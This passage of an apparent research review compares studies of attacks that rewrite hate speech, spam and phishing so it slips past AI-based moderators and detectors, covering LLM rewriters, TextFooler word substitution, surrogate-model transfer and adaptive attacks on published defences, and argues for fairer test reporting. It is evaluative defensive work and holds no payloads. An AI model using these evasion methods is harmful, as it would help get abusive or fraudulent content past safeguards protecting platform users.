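GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 12.3% of cases, largely because it seldom made a real attempt. In 79.5% of cases it refused, gave a warning or produced a version that complied with the rules. It made a real attempt in the other 20.5%, and about 60% of those attempts succeeded. That rate may overstate its ability if it agreed to rewrite mainly the milder posts, but it suggests that an attacker with an equally capable model that didn't refuse would succeed much more often.

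The same model rewrote the text and judged whether its meaning had survived, so changing the attacker's model also changed the judge. Some of the difference between DeepSeek and Qwen could therefore come from one model judging more strictly than the other. A better comparison would use the same judge for every attacker.

Research on phishing gives another reason not to rely on one attacker's model. *SoK* (2025), a review of phishing messages written by language models, reports that changing only the model significantly changed the detection rate of every detector tested. The direction of the change depended on the detector, so the model whose messages were hardest for one detector to catch was not necessarily the hardest for another.

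### Whether the meaning survives

To check the automatic meaning scores, Jian and colleagues had people read 438 rewrites that had passed a moderator. Of those the model had counted as successes, people agreed that 84% were still harmful. Of those it had rejected as no longer harmful enough, people thought that 77% still were. (The paper lists 272 rewrites in the first group, although its sampling method allowed for at most 260, so these percentages may be slightly off.)

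The researchers call their success rates a conservative lower bound because the model rejected so many rewrites that people considered harmful. But it also accepted some that people considered harmless, so the average of 80.3% could be too high as well as too low. Applying both error rates puts the true average between about 67% and 82%, depending on how many of the remaining rewrites had passed the moderator.

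*HateBench* (2025), by Shen and colleagues, tests hate speech detectors and shows the effect of checking the meaning more clearly. The researchers took 120 hateful texts written by language models, all of which had been caught by each of three detectors: Google's Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and an open model called TweetHate. They then ran automatic attacks on each detector. In one attack, a language model paraphrased the whole text repeatedly until a version passed. Another used TextFooler, a program that replaces words. TextFooler often replaced the word for the group under attack, which could make the text harmless, so the researchers also ran a version that could not change those words.

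People then judged up to 30 altered texts for each combination of attack and detector. The table shows each attack's success rate multiplied by the share of its successful texts that people judged to be as hateful as the original and aimed at the same group.

| Attack | Perspective: passed | Passed and still hateful | OpenAI: passed | Passed and still hateful | TweetHate: passed | Passed and still hateful |
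|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 82% | 29% | 94% | 42% | 83% | 33% |
| TextFooler | 97% | 71% | 97% | 90% | 98% | 84% |
| TextFooler, restricted | 85% | 81% | 96% | 92% | 95% | 95% |

When an attack must both fool the detector and preserve the text's meaning to count as a success, the restricted version of TextFooler is the strongest of the three attacks, and paraphrasing succeeds less than half of the time. If fooling the detector is enough, paraphrasing looks nearly as effective as replacing words, and the restricted TextFooler appears weaker than the original. The paraphrasing model was told to keep the original meaning, but it was small, and a better model could probably succeed more often.

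In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated these attacks on the same 120 texts and got similar success rates. They also found a mistake in how Shen and colleagues had chosen the texts. A text counted as caught by OpenAI's detector if it scored above 0.055, but as an evasion if it scored below 0.37. Six of the 120 texts therefore counted as successful evasions before they were altered. On a new random sample chosen with consistent thresholds, success rates were 6.2 percentage points lower on average. OpenAI has since replaced the detector, and the new one was slightly more robust.

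Becker and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to label a larger collection of generated texts. Its labels matched human labels on about 88% of a sample overall, but on only 64% of the texts written by OPT, an older model whose output was often incoherent.

### Attempts and feedback

TextFooler needed between 207 and 329 queries per text on average, and received the detector's score after each one. Shen and colleagues also tested a sender who submits each text to the detector only once. This sender trains a surrogate on the detector's labels for about 5,800 other texts, then runs TextFooler against the surrogate. The surrogates gave the same label as the detectors on 93% to 96% of ordinary texts, but only 21% to 51% of the altered texts got past the real detectors. Agreement on ordinary texts therefore greatly overstates how well an attack on a surrogate will transfer to the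 real detector.

The sender still has to obtain the 5,800 labels, but only once. With 100 labels, 23% of the altered texts got past TweetHate, compared with about 50% when the sender had the full set. Shen and colleagues suggest looking for bursts of very similar queries, which should expose a direct attack. They recommend watching for surrogate training in the same way, but that may be harder because the texts a sender submits for labelling can all be different.

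Jian and colleagues' attacker made fewer attempts per post but got more information from each. With an average of 22 posts in a cluster, 12 rounds gave it over 260 verdicts, each with a written reason, for improving one strategy. Few platforms explain their decisions in that much detail. Chen, Huang and Dhingra found that a detector's explanations helped an attacker write more convincing fake news. The reasons may have made a considerable difference here too, but Jian and colleagues didn't test this by running the attack with verdicts alone.

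### Two email tests without an adaptive attacker

Two recent studies of email filters give more reassuring results for some kinds of rewriting, but in neither study did the attacker revise a message after it was blocked. Hotoğlu and colleagues used one neural filter's spam scores for individual words to decide which words to change, then tested the altered emails on six filters. On the Enron collection, replacing the chosen words with synonyms lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points.

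TextFooler also replaces words with similar ones, yet it got past the hate-speech detectors almost every time. It could try another word whenever a replacement failed, whereas Hotoğlu and colleagues made no change if a chosen word had no synonym. The tasks and detectors also differed, so retrying may not explain the whole gap. But the small drop in accuracy doesn't show that the filters would withstand a spammer who kept trying other words.

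The researchers also had GPT-3.5 write 500 spam emails and 500 legitimate ones from scratch. Five of the filters classified only 32% to 46% of these correctly, while the sixth, a small pretrained language model (DistilBERT), got 71% right. The paper uses "false positive" for both legitimate mail marked as spam and spam marked as legitimate, so it is hard to tell how much spam got through.

Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested three large language models on rewritten versions of 189 phishing emails that all three had caught before rewriting. GPT-4o rephrased each email once in professional business language, without feedback from the detectors. Like most of the restyling tests on fake news, this measures the effect of a single change of tone, not of rewriting an email repeatedly until it evades detection.

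### False positives

Few of the rephrased phishing emails got through, but the models that missed the fewest also flagged the most legitimate mail. The last column of the table comes from a separate test by Hasan and colleagues on 170 legitimate emails in English.

| Model | Rephrased phishing missed | Legitimate emails wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 0% | 24.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 10.0% |
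| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7% | 2.4% |

Few organisations could use Grok-3 as a filter because it blocks nearly a quarter of legitimate mail, although it looks the most robust on the phishing results alone. Lowering the false positive rate is difficult when a model returns only a label.

Jian and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure false positives, so a moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect result in their test. This also affects comparisons between the seven large models, because those that let fewer rewrites through may block more posts of every kind.

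Judging by the detectors' precision and recall in Shen and colleagues' experiment, Perspective wrongly flagged about 22% of harmless generated texts and TweetHate about 8%. If Shen and colleagues used the same thresholds for the attacks, TextFooler succeeded even though Perspective was set to block far too much. Becker and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best overall F1, and found that nearly every detector then wrongly flagged many harmless texts about gay people. An average false positive rate can hide errors that affect one group of users much more than others.

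### What a fair test has to report

An attack success rate means little unless readers also know how many attempts the attacker made, what feedback the attacker received, whether the study checked that the rewritten text kept its meaning, and what the detector's false positive rate was. These studies differ in all four, so readers can't rank the detectors by comparing success rates.

| Test | Attempts per text | Feedback to the attacker | Check on the meaning | False positive rate |
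|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | 12 rounds | verdicts and written reasons | language model, partly checked by people | not measured |
| Shen and colleagues, TextFooler | 207 to 329 on average | detector's scores | people, on a sample | not reported for the attacks |
| Shen and colleagues, surrogate | 1 | labels for other texts | automatic similarity measures | not reported for the attacks |
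| Hotoğlu and colleagues | 1 | word scores from one filter | none reported | unclear |
| Hasan and colleagues | 1 | none | none reported | 2.4% to 24.1%, on separate emails |

The reported number of attempts should include those used to train a surrogate or develop a shared strategy. The report should also name the attacker's model, since changing it changed the result against Gemini from 73.0% to 12.3%. A test of a defence also needs an undefended classifier, attacked with equal effort, to calculate the recovered share.

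### Re-testing published defences

Researchers in other areas of machine learning have often designed attacks for specific published defences, and *TriShieldRAG* (2026) recounts several examples. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten methods of detecting altered inputs by optimising their attacks against whatever each method measured. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven appeared strong because they obfuscated their gradients, which an attack program uses to improve its changes. Attacks designed to work around the obfuscation broke them. A later study had similar results with 13 more defences.

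Voting over randomly altered copies of a text raises the same concern, because it can also leave an attack program without useful feedback. Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks broke most of the AI defences they tested, recommend that such tests include human attackers.

Defences for text classifiers have had less of this scrutiny. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) reviews four recent defences, three of them for text classifiers, that use diffusion, which adds random noise and then removes it. This is meant to remove the attacker's changes along with the noise. According to the survey, nobody has yet tested any of the four against an attacker who optimises changes to survive the cleaning, although researchers have already attacked similar image defences this way.
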